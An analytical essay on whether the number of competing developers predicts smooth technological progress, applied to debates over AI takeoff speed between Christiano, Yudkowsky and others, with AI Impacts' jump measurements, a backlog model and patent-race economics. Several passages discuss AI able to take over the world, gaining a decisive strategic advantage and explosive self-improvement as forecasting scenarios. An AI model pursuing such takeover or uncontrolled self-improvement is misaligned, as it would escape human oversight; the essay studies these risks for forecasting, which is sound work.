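# The number of competing developers as a predictor of smooth technological progress

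## What the claim says and how a jump is measured

Forecasters of artificial intelligence (AI) disagree about whether the takeoff, the period in which machines go from roughly human ability to far beyond it, will consist of many small improvements or one sudden leap. One argument for a gradual takeoff is based on the number of organizations doing the work. When many well-funded competitors are trying to improve the same thing, each has a reason to make any easy improvement before a rival does, so easy improvements are made quickly and progress comes in small steps. Without competition, a large improvement can remain possible for a very long time and then happen all at once. The usual example is biological evolution, which produced humans from ape-like ancestors in a geologically short time.

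The forecast, by analogy, is that takeoff will be gradual if AI research is like a crowded industry and sudden if it is like evolution. In *Takeoff speeds*, the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano (2018) contrasted a breakthrough within a small group with a continuous acceleration spread much more widely. This contrast already ties how sudden the change will be to how many people bring it about.

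Whether progress is smooth matters mostly because it affects how much warning people get. *My thoughts on takeoff speeds*, a forum post that discusses Christiano's essay, points out that slow enough progress might leave time to prepare for the next increase in capability. AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of AI, argues in its survey of past technologies, *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), that advanced AI arriving through a large jump would be more likely to come sooner than predicted, to surprise people and to shift power. The chance of a jump also affects which research is worth doing. Extrapolating today's trends to a date for human-level AI makes sense if the trends will hold, but if they might break, it is better to work out how to prepare or how to get a warning.

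### Terms

A *field* is the set of people and organizations trying to improve the same measure of performance. People dispute where its boundary lies. For example, a two-person start-up with an odd approach might overtake an industry of large companies. The jump happened in a crowded field if the start-up counts as part of the industry, but in a nearly empty one, as the claim predicts, if its approach counts as a field of its own. Anyone free to choose the boundary afterwards can therefore make the jump count for or against the claim.

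A *developer* is an organization that decides for itself what research to pursue in a field. Two laboratories that report to the same research director count as one developer, even if they have different names.

A *low-hanging improvement* is a gain that existing knowledge and resources allow and that takes little effort to find. The *backlog* is the larger stock of improvements possible at a given time that nobody has made yet, including the ones that are hard to find. *Takeoff Speeds and Discontinuities*, part of a series that models the debate over AI risk, describes a similar idea that forecasters call a *hardware overhang*. It uses the term for a situation in which so much computing hardware exists when the first human-level AI appears that the AI's owners can copy it cheaply or speed it up at once.

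*Lumpiness* is the size of individual discoveries, regardless of how many people are looking for them. If only two discoveries separate today's AI from human-level AI, each must be a large advance, whereas two hundred could all be small. Some technologies may be lumpy in a stronger sense, because they do little until the last part is in place. *Takeoff Speeds and Discontinuities* gives the example of whole brain emulation, the detailed copying of a brain in software. A copy that is 99% finished presumably has far less than 99% of the brain's abilities. Competition might make such a discovery happen sooner, but it can't divide it into smaller steps.

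A *jump*, finally, is an advance well above what the earlier trend predicted, expressed in years of progress at the earlier rate.

### Number, money and variety

Most statements of the claim don't distinguish between how many developers there are, how much they spend in total, and how differently they search. These usually rise together, since a promising field attracts firms, money and ideas, but one can change without the others.

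For example, in an online exchange (Yudkowsky and Christiano, 2021), Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk who expects a sudden takeoff, restated Christiano's view as one about a competitive environment in which everybody is already spending what they can afford. Christiano accepted the part about money, saying that things are easier to improve when people have spent little on them. He attributed the sudden progress of AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, to the best results coming from a large lab instead of individual programmers. In his account, the budget rose enormously, but the number of developers need not have changed.

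Suppose two of six developers merge and keep their combined budget. The number of developers falls to five, but total spending stays the same. Variety may also stay the same, or it may fall because the new management closes one of the two research programs. Someone who thinks total spending makes progress smooth should expect progress to stay as smooth as before. Someone who thinks variety makes it smooth should worry if a program closes, and should worry about as much if the six had never merged but had all copied one another's methods. Only someone who thinks the number of independent decision-makers matters in itself should object to the merger as such.

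### Measuring a jump in years

Natural units are no use for comparing jumps across fields, because nobody can say whether 300 extra miles per hour is more or less of a leap than 60 extra degrees. AI Impacts gets round this by converting every advance into time. According to AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation*, the researchers first choose a measure of performance and collect the best known value at each date. For each new record they work out the average yearly progress between the previous record and some earlier point, which they select by judgment. Then they ask how long the old trend would have needed to deliver the new gain, and subtract the time that really passed:

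jump in years = (new record − previous record) ÷ (earlier progress per year) − (years since previous record)

AI Impacts calls a jump in technological progress a discontinuity and measures it by how many years the same progress would have taken at the previous rate. It classes discontinuities of at least ten years as substantial and those of at least a hundred years as large.

The official airspeed record shows how a jump is measured. On 20 August 1955 a US Air Force pilot reached 822 mph, which Guinness World Records' *1956* describes as the first supersonic speed to meet the rules of the Fédération Aéronautique Internationale (FAI), the body that ratifies aviation records. On 10 March 1956 Peter Twiss flew a British jet, the Fairey Delta 2, over a course at Chichester. FAI's official entry, *Peter Twiss (GBR)*, gives his speed as 1,822 km/h, or about 1,132 mph. Until then, according to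 AI Impacts' *Historic trends in flight airspeed records* (2020), the record had risen by an average of 16 mph a year since 1903. At that rate, a gain of 310 mph is a little over 19 years of progress. Subtracting the half year or so between the two flights leaves a jump of about 19 years. AI Impacts found no other jump of more than ten years in the airspeed records from 1903 to 1976.

That figure depends on drawing the earlier trend as a straight line. If the trend is instead drawn as steady percentage growth, from the roughly 7 mph of the Wright brothers' first flight to the 822 mph of 1955, it rises by nearly 10% a year. On that trend the Fairey Delta 2 arrived only about three years early, well short of the ten-year threshold for a jump. The straight line follows AI Impacts' general rule of treating a record as linear unless it curves upward. In ambiguous cases, though, the researchers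 lean towards percentage growth, and deciding which cases are ambiguous requires judgment.

The size of a jump also depends on where the trend begins. AI Impacts found no jump of more than ten years in land speed records when it drew one line through all of them. When it split the same records into several successive lines, it found four, of 12, 13, 25 and 13 years. The same gain equals more years of progress at a slow recent rate than at the average rate over the whole history, so a researcher who is quick to recognize a new trend can find jumps that another would miss. To reduce this problem, AI Impacts sensibly marks some jumps as "robust", but the label still depends on a researcher's judgment that the earlier trend was clear enough, and the departure from it plain enough, that no reasonable line would have predicted the new point.

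Whether a jump appears also depends on the measure chosen. According to Guinness World Records, the FAI did not accept Chuck Yeager's earlier supersonic flight as a record because his plane was rocket-powered and a bomber had carried it into the air. Rocket planes launched that way had passed 1,600 mph before the end of 1953. If the list of records included them, the Fairey Delta 2 would not have set one.

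Explosives are a more extreme case. Nuclear weapons were a jump of about 7,000 years in energy released per unit of weight, yet AI Impacts could not establish that they clearly improved cost-effectiveness, though it calls its evidence on this weak. Even for a simple machine like the cotton gin, which separates cotton fibers from seeds, AI Impacts lists eight measures that a new gin might improve, from cotton cleaned per worker per day to the number of injuries. For a claim about competition, the relevant measure is the one developers were competing on, because a leap in a feature nobody was trying to improve is no evidence against the claim that having many competitors makes progress smoother.

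The formula probably undercounts the events that matter most for this claim, which are sudden releases of a backlog. It subtracts the years that have passed, so a field that stands still for a century and then makes a century's worth of progress overnight scores zero, as AI Impacts points out. Such a release would look more or less like that, and the formula detects it only when the gain exceeds the old trend.

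The ten-year threshold is also coarse for a young, fast-moving field like AI. Eight years of AI progress in a single week would be astonishing, but it would not count as a substantial jump.

AI Impacts looked for technologies in which someone suspected a jump, so the share of its cases that contain one is at best an upper limit for technology in general. The calculation also uses only dates and performance figures, so anyone testing the claim with it has to find out separately how many developers were pursuing the record and how much they were spending.

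### Smooth is not the same as slow

After the Fairey Delta 2, airspeed records rose by an average of 129 mph a year until 1965, about eight times the earlier pace. At that rate, a gain of 310 mph is worth about two and a half years of progress. Progress can be both fast and smooth, because smoothness depends on whether each step is in line with the previous ones, not on how much changes in a year. A field that added 129 mph every year would be perfectly smooth, even though it would gain as much in a decade as it would have in about eighty years at the earlier pace.

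The vocabulary of takeoff makes the two easy to confuse. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, as AI Impacts summarizes him, sorts takeoffs by duration. A slow one lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days. Christiano defines a slow takeoff as one in which world output doubles over some complete four-year interval before it first doubles within a single year. Doubling in four years means growth of about 19% a year, compared with roughly 3% for the world economy now. A "slow" takeoff in Christiano's sense would therefore bring very rapid change, and it could easily count as moderate on Bostrom's scale.

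*Takeoff Speeds and Discontinuities* separates the question of whether there will be a jump around human-level AI from the question of how fast the economy will grow afterwards. According to the paper, neither Christiano nor the economist Robin Hanson expects a jump. Yet Hanson expects the economy to end up doubling every few weeks or months, and Christiano expects growth to keep accelerating, with doublings on the order of a year along the way. If the claim about competition is right, having many developers would make AI less likely to depart from its trend, but it would not make the trend less steep, and the warning this provided might be only a matter of months.

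The size of a jump also depends on whether one plots the best result in the field or the best result of a single developer. A newcomer that copies published methods can go from nothing to nearly the best in the world in a year, a large jump for that developer that barely changes the field's best result. Christiano told Yudkowsky that he expected such jumps in individual AI projects but not at the state of the art, where the leading projects have already made the easy improvements.

 

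A newcomer can also improve steadily but faster than everyone else, in which case the shape of the field's curve depends on when it releases its systems. The curve bends upward if the newcomer releases a system as soon as it is slightly ahead, but jumps if it waits until it is far ahead, even though the company's own progress was steady. Christiano was betting on early release, and he expected the size of the visible steps in AI to depend on arbitrary decisions about when to release something. Release decisions can also hide a jump, because a developer that makes a sudden advance but publishes it in installments leaves a smooth public record.

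## The case for smooth progress in crowded fields, and the objections

Christiano's original case for a gradual takeoff, made in a 2018 essay, hardly mentions competitors. His short summary of the essay, *Arguments about fast takeoff*, reduces the case to two claims: a worse version of something is easier to build than the finished thing, and a worse version of artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly an AI that can do any intellectual work a person can) would have almost as large an impact. If both are true, the worse version comes first and changes the world a great deal before the better one exists. He thought history mostly fitted this pattern, with nuclear weapons as the biggest exception. According to Scott Alexander's overview of the debate, *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, some of this goes back to Hanson, who defended gradual takeoff before Christiano.

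Competition gives developers a reason to build a less capable AI early rather than wait for a better one. In a passage of *Takeoff speeds* that Yudkowsky and Christiano went through in 2021, Christiano supposed that somebody can raise $X to train an AI that could take over the world. Six months earlier, he argued, it was almost certainly worth somebody's while to raise $X/2, train an AI that would merely transform the world, and make absurd profits for six months. The same reasoning applies to the AI before that one, so people looking for profit build the intermediate systems. A lone developer would want those profits too, but rivals add a penalty for waiting, because a developer that holds back may lose the profits to somebody else.

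### The argument in steps

In an online comment thread that followed the 2021 discussions, Christiano set out a more general argument about technology. Slightly reworded, its premises are:

1. If a goal is obviously very valuable, many people will work on it, and between them they may try many approaches.
2. In fields with a lot of spending and a lot of impact, most technological progress is gradual, on most ways of measuring it.
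3. AI is a field of this kind, and nobody has given a good reason to treat it as an exception.

So AI will probably improve gradually. Christiano acknowledged exceptions such as nuclear weapons, but he thought people could have given excellent reasons in advance to expect that one, and he had heard no comparable reasons for AI.

Christiano's claim that valuable goals attract workers is about people, and he holds it a little less firmly than his claim about technology. When he and Yudkowsky resumed their discussion in late September 2021, he said that making something valuable generally takes a lot of work, and that the more people have looked around in an area, the surer one can be that doing much better will take a lot more. Christiano thinks the Wright brothers, an apparent counterexample, had little competition in achieving powered flight because the first aeroplane was nearly useless.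 Someone had to make it much better before it mattered, and by then aviation was turning into an industry.

Yudkowsky answered that he also thinks things often take a lot of work, so their disagreement must lie elsewhere. He argued that Christiano's conclusion also depends on assuming that the work will cost something like $100 billion, that several parties will invest $10 billion first, and that $10 billion will already buy a large part of the benefit because there are no big thresholds on the way. He thought that some achievements take 20 people, or 200, and that teams of core researchers often don't scale well past 50.

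Christiano is less certain than the premises might suggest. In the comment thread he gave a probability of about 30% to a fast takeoff, meaning one not preceded by a four-year doubling of world output, and perhaps 10–20% to the more extreme events Yudkowsky imagines. He had chosen that threshold because he thought such a takeoff would break any plausible historical precedent. Another participant then pointed to two apparent precedents in one long-run series of world output, around the time farming began. Christiano conceded the mistake, though he distrusted the numbers.

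### How fast the money arrives

Yudkowsky's extra premises are mostly about money, and Christiano accepts that his own forecast depends on it. In their exchange, Christiano guessed that the world was spending around $10 billion a year on AI research and development (R&D) and $100 billion on R&D for computing hardware. He expected the total to be more like trillions by the time AI was transforming the economy, so anyone hoping to leap ahead would have to beat an industry spending that much on R&D.

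But he added that his view moves towards Yudkowsky's if the world goes from spending $100 billion on R&D in the field's whole history to spending $1 trillion in a single year. Presumably this is because so much new money would pay for many improvements at once, leaving no time for smaller projects to make the intermediate ones.

This condition is extreme. If spending grows by a constant factor g every year, each year's spending is about g − 1 times all previous spending combined. A budget that doubles every year is therefore about equal to all previous spending, and one that triples is about twice as large as all previous spending. Christiano's trillion is ten times previous spending, which would need growth of about elevenfold a year, far faster than annual doubling. He didn't say where between these two growth rates his argument starts to fail.

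The condition also implies that the amount invested matters more than the number of firms. Spending a trillion dollars in one year would weaken the argument whether the money came from one company or fifty. Conversely, Christiano thought that once investment reaches hundreds of billions, it is hard for anyone to pull ahead, though it could still happen. Yudkowsky granted this for computer chips, where it is hard to produce 50% better transistors before TSMC, the Taiwanese manufacturer, does. Neither of them relied on the number of firms to argue this.

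AI's growth since 2021 offers a rough check on whether it has become the kind of field the argument requires. Suppose someone who expects a fast takeoff thinks it could begin when AI earns anywhere from $10 million to $10 trillion a year, with each of the six tenfold steps in that range equally likely. If revenue passes $10 billion without a takeoff, that rules out three of the steps, so this person had given that outcome a 50% chance. Someone who was sure that revenue would have to become very large first had given it 100%. The evidence would then favor the gradual view by two to one, or by three to one if revenue passes $100 billion without a takeoff.

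AI revenue has passed $10 billion, so gradualists can claim modest support, though the range is arbitrary. The revenue doesn't support everyone who now expects a takeoff very soon. Christiano's slow takeoff requires AI to transform the economy first, so a takeoff that began before then would be fast in his sense.

### Where the field ends

A critic in the comment thread doubted that anyone could test the argument, because the boundary of a field is easy to redraw after a jump. When the Wright brothers began, few people were working on heavier-than-air flight, but flight in general, including balloons and airships, was fairly crowded. Likewise, if a small group built transformative AI by an unexpected method, a defender of Christiano could call that method an uncrowded field.

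Christiano does sometimes define a field narrowly. In a 2021 discussion of AI forecasting with Yudkowsky and Ajeya Cotra, another researcher who works on such forecasts, he said that you can't infer much about the game of Go from heavy investment in "Better Software", because people had spent very little on Go itself. This resembles the excuse the critic complained of, except that Go is a goal and Technology X is a method. Christiano's next remark depends on that difference. To excuse a sudden AI takeover in the same way, he said, one would have to claim that nobody was working on gaining a decisive strategic advantage, meaning enough of a lead to dominate everyone else. It wouldn't be enough to claim that they had looked in the wrong place and someone else had a cleverer idea.

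If a field is defined by its goal, a small team with a strange method is part of the crowded field it overtakes, and its jump counts against the theory. Christiano accepted this in the thread. He said he would be surprised to see an uncrowded technology rapidly overtake the best existing one at a task people care a lot about, even a task as broad as making money. He thought this happens sometimes but accounts for a minority of progress. His answer seems good for future cases, as long as forecasters name the goal beforehand. For past cases, historians still have to decide in hindsight what people were trying to do, and they can describe the same workshop as pursuing flight, gliding or fame.

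The critic also asked why start-ups so often succeed where large companies failed, if competitors take the easy gains. One participant suggested counting the start-ups that fail too. If start-ups as a group earned 100% a year while the rest of the economy earned 5%, people would clearly be leaving large gains untaken, which would be evidence against the theory. If the group earned 10%, that would be a normal reward for risk. The critic replied that average returns are the wrong measure, because investors' average expectations can rise smoothly while events themselves happen in jumps.

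I think the critic's reply exposes a gap in the argument, and financial markets make it easy to see.

Yudkowsky pointed out that financial markets have many more participants than the car or semiconductor industries, and much lower barriers to entry, yet prices still swing late and wildly. His example was Evergrande, an indebted Chinese property company that he had been reading about for weeks before markets reacted sharply. Even a perfectly working market would have sudden price changes, because traders can act early only on what they can foresee. Likewise, competing developers can make early only the improvements that somebody can foresee. In later talks between Yudkowsky and Christiano, Yudkowsky's colleague Rob Bensinger made the same point about AI research, saying that researchers in an efficient field don't know everything and an undiscovered fact of physics can still surprise them.

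Defining the field more broadly also makes progress look smoother purely through averaging, since the separate jumps of the narrow fields within it partly cancel out. This holds only if no narrow field dominates the total. The Manhattan Project, the wartime program that built the atomic bomb, may have been a small jump for military technology averaged over all its branches, but the branch in which it happened mattered far more than most.

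### Which way the causation runs

Even if crowded fields do progress smoothly, the crowd may not be the cause. The critic who raised the boundary problem also proposed that small steps attract the crowd. A field full of small, profitable improvements can employ many people because most of the work doesn't take extraordinary talent, whereas a field with only a few very large improvements left has room for only the few people who can contribute. If so, the number of people working on AI is evidence about the kind of progress AI is making today, but only weak evidence about whether something much larger lies ahead.

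Part of Christiano's case holds even if small steps attract crowds. A crowded field is still a sign of small steps, and a forecaster can use that sign without knowing what causes it. On this account, though, a change in the number of developers doesn't imply a change in how smooth progress is. If two AI developers merged, the discoveries waiting to be made would be as large as before, so the merger would be no reason to expect more jumps.

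Christiano argued that people can usually see a larger advance coming. A new approach tends to start out worse than the established one. In small fields nobody pays attention to it until it has overtaken the established approach, but in big fields people typically notice it well before then and invest a significant fraction of what the established approach receives. He thought this was true of solar power, digital computers, early cars and deep learning, the method behind current AI. An observer can then see two continuous curves of performance, one for each approach, and estimate when they will cross. Progress may be faster after they cross, which would bend the field's overall curve upward without a jump.

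The critic largely agreed that new ideas change the rate of progress more often than they cause a sudden jump. But forecasters who extrapolate from the trend before such a change will still be wrong about what follows. Someone else doubted that even changes in the rate are common, and cited the chip designer Jim Keller's remark that Moore's law, the long steady growth in the number of transistors on a chip, is a series of separate techniques. Each works for a while, runs out and is replaced by another, yet the replacements hardly show in the overall trend.

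More recent versions of the argument apply it to whatever might replace large language models. Suppose a new method could eventually produce a superintelligence on a single gaming computer. Defenders say that more than a year earlier, somebody would probably have run a cruder form of the method on a huge cluster of machines and automated large parts of AI research. This assumes that a cruder form would be useful. Someone who thinks very little R&D separates the first version that works at all from a superhuman one has no reason to expect an interval that long.

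### Whether manufacturing is the right comparison

Yudkowsky thought that *Takeoff speeds* took for granted its most important assumption, that AI would resemble a highly competitive manufacturing industry. In such an industry, many firms add many small innovations and the product scores perhaps 10% better every year. In his exchange with Christiano, Yudkowsky complained that Christiano treated smooth progress as the default, showed that each argument for a jump might be wrong, and then returned to the default. Someone who started with sudden takeoff as the default could use the same method to reach the opposite conclusion.

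Yudkowsky expects AI that improves AI to have a threshold like that of a nuclear reactor. When an atom splits, it releases neutrons that can split more atoms. The multiplication factor k is the average number of new splits each split causes, so after n rounds the reaction is kⁿ times its original size. After ten thousand rounds, a reaction with k at 0.999 shrinks to about 0.005% of its original size, while one with k at 1.001 grows about 22,000 times larger. A 0.2% difference in k therefore determines whether the reaction dies out or grows exponentially, and having more competitors wouldn't change that. Yudkowsky also asked where to find the cryptocurrency that came a year before Bitcoin, used 95% of its ideas and handled a tenth of the transactions.

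Christiano replied that years before any AI could improve itself explosively within a day, an earlier AI would have been able to do so within a month, and the explosion would have happened then. He pictured AI doubling the speed of the whole field of AI research, then doubling it again after six months, and again after three more. If the intervals kept halving, they would add up to 12 months (6 + 3 + 1.5 + …), so his smooth alternative to Yudkowsky's threshold could still be over very quickly.

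Christiano and colleagues made more progress on the choice of comparison. Christiano said AI would be like early computers, aeroplanes, rockets, cars, trains, solar panels, genome sequencing "or basically anything else", while Yudkowsky was predicting it would be like nuclear weapons. Christiano denied having handpicked smooth examples, and asked for any other technology with the sudden impact Yudkowsky had in mind. Yudkowsky suspected that people who like smooth graphs can always find industries that have them. He said one could even make the atomic bomb look like business as usual by plotting destruction against the spending of the whole arms industry.

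AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* supports Christiano's view that large jumps have been rare. However, AI Impacts excludes cases in which a measure first rises above zero, because this has to happen once for every measure that starts at zero. Some of Yudkowsky's favorite examples, such as the first working aeroplane, are at least partly of this kind. So we can't infer from the rarity of jumps in established trends how much a new kind of machine will do when it first works.

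In talks with Yudkowsky and Christiano, Bensinger and the AI researcher Rohin Shah disagreed about how much we can learn from such rates. Bensinger said that what people find impressive has no bearing on physics, so the effects of the first AGI depend on how general intelligence works, and the history of steam engines and telescopes is nearly irrelevant. He compared relying on that history to standing in a bookshop and worrying that most shops don't sell books. Shah thought that if sudden large impacts are very rare across many fields, there is probably a reason, even if nobody knows it. He would start from a probability of about 5% that AGI would have such an impact, using one technology in twenty as an illustrative rate, and raise it if AGI turned out to work in a qualitatively different way from existing AI, as nuclear bombs did from gunpowder.

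Shah's position seems the better starting point, and it answers the charge that the comparison has no justification. But it is much weaker than Christiano's premises make it sound, because it depends entirely on whether AGI will be a larger version of existing AI. Christiano thinks it will. He said deep learning was scaling up more and more predictably, and its new ideas were increasingly worth about as much as a modest increase in model size. Yudkowsky thinks AGI will be an innovation, like the first reactor, and the industry around it will show little sign of it beforehand.

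### Easy gains in new capabilities

Developers in a crowded field make the easy improvements to whatever capabilities they are working on. A capability that nobody has yet pursued still has easy improvements left, so once developers have a reason to pursue it, progress can come in a burst, however many developers there are.

Christiano agrees that neglected features change rapidly all the time, but he argues in *Takeoff speeds* that AI developers will be trying to make their systems useful. If a capability is extremely useful, they will want it as early as possible and will accept a slower or more expensive system to get it, so it will first appear in a weak form. This argument is convincing for a capability whose value is obvious in advance, but less so for one that seems pointless until it reaches a certain level or until someone combines it with another.

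Sorting algorithms show how large an untaken gain can be. A simple method of sorting a list of n items makes roughly n² comparisons, while a good one makes roughly n log n. For a million items, the good method needs about 20 million comparisons instead of a trillion, a roughly 50,000-fold reduction that no series of small refinements to the simple method would achieve.

A participant in an earlier discussion of Christiano's essay offered such discoveries as precedents for a sudden takeoff, but admitted that they are uncommon in problems many people care about. After someone finds a nearly optimal method, no gain of that size remains, so a popular problem might have one or two such jumps in all of history. The jumps seemed less unusual to the participant among the many problems that hardly anyone works on. Christiano said he knew of no case with significant economic impact, and that his view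 would change a lot if such cases turned out to be common. This pattern is what he would expect if large gains run out as more people work on a problem, but it doesn't show whether AI has already had its one or two jumps.

Investment can also come late to a new technology. Christiano said in the 2021 thread that, as far as he knew, cars replaced horses slowly, after a long run of bad cars. He also found it implausible that more than 30% of progress comes from outsiders leaping over the competition. One participant replied that the bad cars strengthen the case for a fast takeoff, because few people invested in cars while they were worse than horses. That left more easy improvements for the engineers who arrived once cars looked promising. The participant's argument also doesn't depend on a figure near 30%, since if a few technologies have most of the impact, even rare leaps could matter more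 than all the gradual progress around them.

### Searching in the wrong place

Horse breeding is evidence against the view that many well-funded competitors will find the easy gains. The pseudonymous writer Gwern pointed out in the thread that rulers, armies and aristocrats spent fortunes on faster horses for thousands of years, since wars could depend on them. Yet they misunderstood heredity so badly that thoroughbred racing, when it began, still brought rapid gains for a while. By Gwern's account, horses have become at least a quarter faster just since the mid-1800s. People eventually became the fastest creatures on Earth because of the engine, which no horse breeder was working on. Gwern's account is a sketch of a long history and lacks a proper series of speeds, but the objection doesn't depend on redrawing the field's boundaries, because the goal was always speed.

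The AI researcher Richard Ngo raised a similar doubt about AI in *Continuing the takeoffs debate*. Evolution seems to have turned something like a chimpanzee into a human through fairly simple changes, and Christiano's reply to that example assumes that people would have made such changes as soon as they could. Ngo asked whether people really will keep pursuing every simple and powerful change to their AI systems. If researchers spend years looking in the wrong direction, they could miss such a change for that long.

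A commenter on Ngo's section about simple changes to chimpanzees agreed that such changes must have existed, or humans could hardly have evolved. The important issue is whether people should be expected to miss them, and the commenter didn't think one could learn much about the speed of takeoff from Ngo's question. Ngo moved only slightly towards expecting a very fast takeoff. When a reader of *Continuing the takeoffs debate* suggested that the reasoning deserved more weight, Ngo replied that by the fourth level of objection and counter-objection he was no longer confident that they were arguing about the right thing.

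Christiano's best reply is his claim that in big industries, the more people have looked for improvements, the less likely they are to have all missed an easy one. But that depends on them looking in different places. The horse breeders shared mistaken ideas about heredity, so another thousand of them would have added very little. AI developers who read the same papers, hire from the same universities and bet on the same method could all miss the same improvement, and counting the developers would not reveal this.

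## Mathematical models of many searchers

In the 2021 comment thread, one participant suggested that how jumpy a field is depends on the lumpiness of its available discoveries and the total effort put into finding them. If lumpiness stays the same, the participant said, more people means smoother progress, so AI would advance more continuously in a world of a trillion people. The critic replied that more people would clearly make progress faster, but asked why they would also make it more continuous.

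The participant had offered one reason, that real progress consists of many separate discoveries whose good and bad luck average out. This is partly right. If a field makes k discoveries of equal size a year at random times, its yearly progress typically varies by about 1/√k of the average, which is 50% for four discoveries and 10% for a hundred. But adding developers makes progress smoother in this way only if they produce more discoveries, and a few very large discoveries would undo the averaging. It also has little to do with Christiano's own reason, that competitors take the easy gains early, which a model can represent only if it includes a backlog of gains not yet taken.

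### A simple backlog model

This model is only an illustration with invented numbers. Suppose improvements of equal size become possible in a field at a rate of m a year, perhaps because of new materials or discoveries elsewhere. N searchers look for these improvements, and each searcher finds any particular one at a rate of r a year. If r is 0.1, a lone searcher takes ten years on average to find a given improvement. Once anyone finds an improvement, the whole field has it.

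When B improvements are open, the field finds NrB of them a year. The backlog grows while that number is below m and shrinks while it is above m, so it settles at

B = m ÷ (Nr)

In the long run the field makes m improvements a year, because it can't make them faster than they become possible. Dividing the backlog by m therefore converts it into years of progress:

backlog in years = 1 ÷ (Nr)

When r is 0.1, the backlog equals 10 years of progress for one searcher, 2 years for five, and half a year for twenty.

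The long-run speed is m, whatever the number of searchers, N. Extra searchers bring a burst of progress while they work through the backlog. The field then returns to its earlier speed, though it stays closer to the limit of what is possible. Its ordinary steps don't get smaller. If improvements become possible at random, independent moments, the searchers also find them at random, independent moments and at the same average rate, whether there is one searcher or twenty. The two cases can't be told apart from the record of past improvements alone, so a smooth record doesn't prove that the backlog is small.

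The number of searchers affects how far progress jumps when a much stronger searcher enters. Suppose the newcomer finds each open improvement at a rate of 10 a year, a hundred times the ordinary rate. If it joins a lone searcher, the field gains about 9.9 years of progress beyond the usual trend, about 9 of them in the first three months. If it joins five searchers, the jump is about 1.9 years, and if it joins twenty, about 0.4. The jump is smaller in a crowded field because fewer improvements were left to find.

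A newcomer no better than the existing searcher has a much milder effect. When it joins a lone searcher, the backlog eventually halves from ten years to five, but the field makes only 1.9 years' worth of progress in the first year, and the pace then gradually slows towards normal. In this model, a jump requires both a large backlog and somebody who can search it far faster than anyone before.

All these figures depend on r. If r were 0.01, even twenty searchers would leave five years of progress undiscovered. Forecasters can't easily measure r for a real field, because they can't count the improvements that haven't been found yet.

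Adding searchers does not make progress less lumpy when a single improvement is large. Suppose one improvement is worth eight years of ordinary progress. Once it becomes possible, a lone searcher takes ten years on average to find it, and twenty searchers take six months. In both cases the improvement arrives as an eight-year jump. Yudkowsky's threshold for self-improving AI would be a discovery of this kind.

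### Fewer searchers, harder work and overlap

The size of the backlog depends only on N multiplied by r. Five searchers who each work four times as effectively leave the same backlog as twenty, so a merger that preserves the combined effort doesn't change it. Similarly, in the economic growth model in *Market Structure and Schumpeterian Growth*, the industry's total demand for research inputs doesn't depend on the number of firms, provided that firms that innovate at the same time then compete on price. Demand is higher if they collude instead.

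In practice, a searcher's finding rate may not rise in proportion to its budget. Suppose it rises only with the square root. Five developers with the combined budget of twenty would each have four times the money but only twice the finding rate, so the backlog would double from half a year to one year. If Yudkowsky is right that large research teams scale badly, concentrating the same total budget in fewer developers would lengthen the backlog in a similar way.

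Searchers may also duplicate one another. A rough way to allow for this is to replace N with an effective number of searchers, the number of fully independent searchers that would cover as much ground:

effective number = N ÷ (1 + (N − 1)c)

Here c is the correlation between any two searchers, from 0 if they are independent to 1 if they are copies. Statisticians use the formula to work out how many independent measurements a set of correlated ones is worth when estimating an average. Applying it to research is only an analogy, but it shows how quickly overlap cancels the benefit of numbers. With r still at 0.1, the backlog in years is:

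| Correlation | 1 searcher | 5 searchers | 20 searchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 2 | 0.5 |
| 0.2 | 10 | 3.6 | 2.4 |
| 0.5 | 10 | 6 | 5.3 |

At a correlation of 0.5, cutting the number of searchers from twenty to five raises the backlog only from about 5.3 years to 6. Even an unlimited number of searchers at that correlation would be equivalent to only two independent ones and would leave a backlog of five years. Five fairly independent searchers, with a correlation of 0.2, leave a smaller backlog than twenty with a correlation of 0.5.

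Gwern's horse breeders shared mistaken ideas about heredity, so all of them missed some of the same improvements. This was a worse problem than partial overlap. Suppose no existing searcher would ever try a tenth of the improvements that become possible. After fifty years, the missed improvements would add up to about five and a half years of progress at the field's actual rate. Someone with better ideas could make them all at once.

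### Many approaches under one roof

One organization can pursue several approaches at the same time, so variety doesn't require many developers. Nelson (1959), in *The Economics of Parallel R and D Efforts*, modeled this for the US Air Force. He treated development as a sequence of decisions where a buyer can pay for several competing designs during the early, cheaper stages and choose among them later. The case for parallel projects was clearest when the advance sought was large, the best design was very uncertain, and prototypes cost little compared with the finished system.

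Trying more approaches raises the chance that at least one works. For example, if each approach has an independent 20% chance of working, the chance of at least one success is 49% with three approaches and 89% with ten. These odds are the same whether the ten approaches belong to ten firms or to one. A field could therefore shrink to a single developer without losing variety, if that developer was willing to pay for all the approaches.

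Its willingness would depend on the cost of each attempt. In *Parallel R&D Paths Revisited*, Scherer (2011) considered projects of which a few are worth far more than the rest. He found that the best number of attempts falls as the cost of each attempt rises. We should therefore expect a field to try fewer ideas when trying one becomes much more expensive, even if its total budget and number of developers stay the same.

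### Patent races

Economists have mostly modeled competing researchers as firms racing for one prize. *Market Structure and Innovation* (Loury, 1979) models identical firms that each make a single investment at the start. A larger investment gives a firm a higher chance of making the discovery at any given moment, and the first firm to make it takes the whole prize. The expected wait for the discovery is one divided by the firms' combined rate of discovery.

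Loury found that each firm invests less as the number of firms grows, because it is less likely to win. The discovery still comes earlier on average, because the extra firms more than make up for the lower investment by each. For example, two firms with a discovery rate of 0.2 a year each would take 2.5 years on average, while four firms at 0.15 each would take about 1.7 years.

Lee and Wilde (1980), in *Market Structure and Innovation: A Reformulation*, changed the model so that each firm pays a fixed cost at the start and a running cost until somebody makes the discovery. If a rival succeeds early, a firm loses the prize but also stops spending, so it has less to lose by working hard in a crowded race. Each firm therefore invests more as the number of rivals grows, reversing the earlier result for individual firms, and the discovery again comes sooner.

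Both models treat the size of the discovery as given, so they are about speed and can't show that competition divides a large advance into small ones. They are relevant to the backlog model, which assumed that r stays the same when N changes. Doubling the number of searchers would reduce the backlog by less than half if Loury's model is more accurate (by a third in the example with four firms), and by more than half if Lee and Wilde's is.

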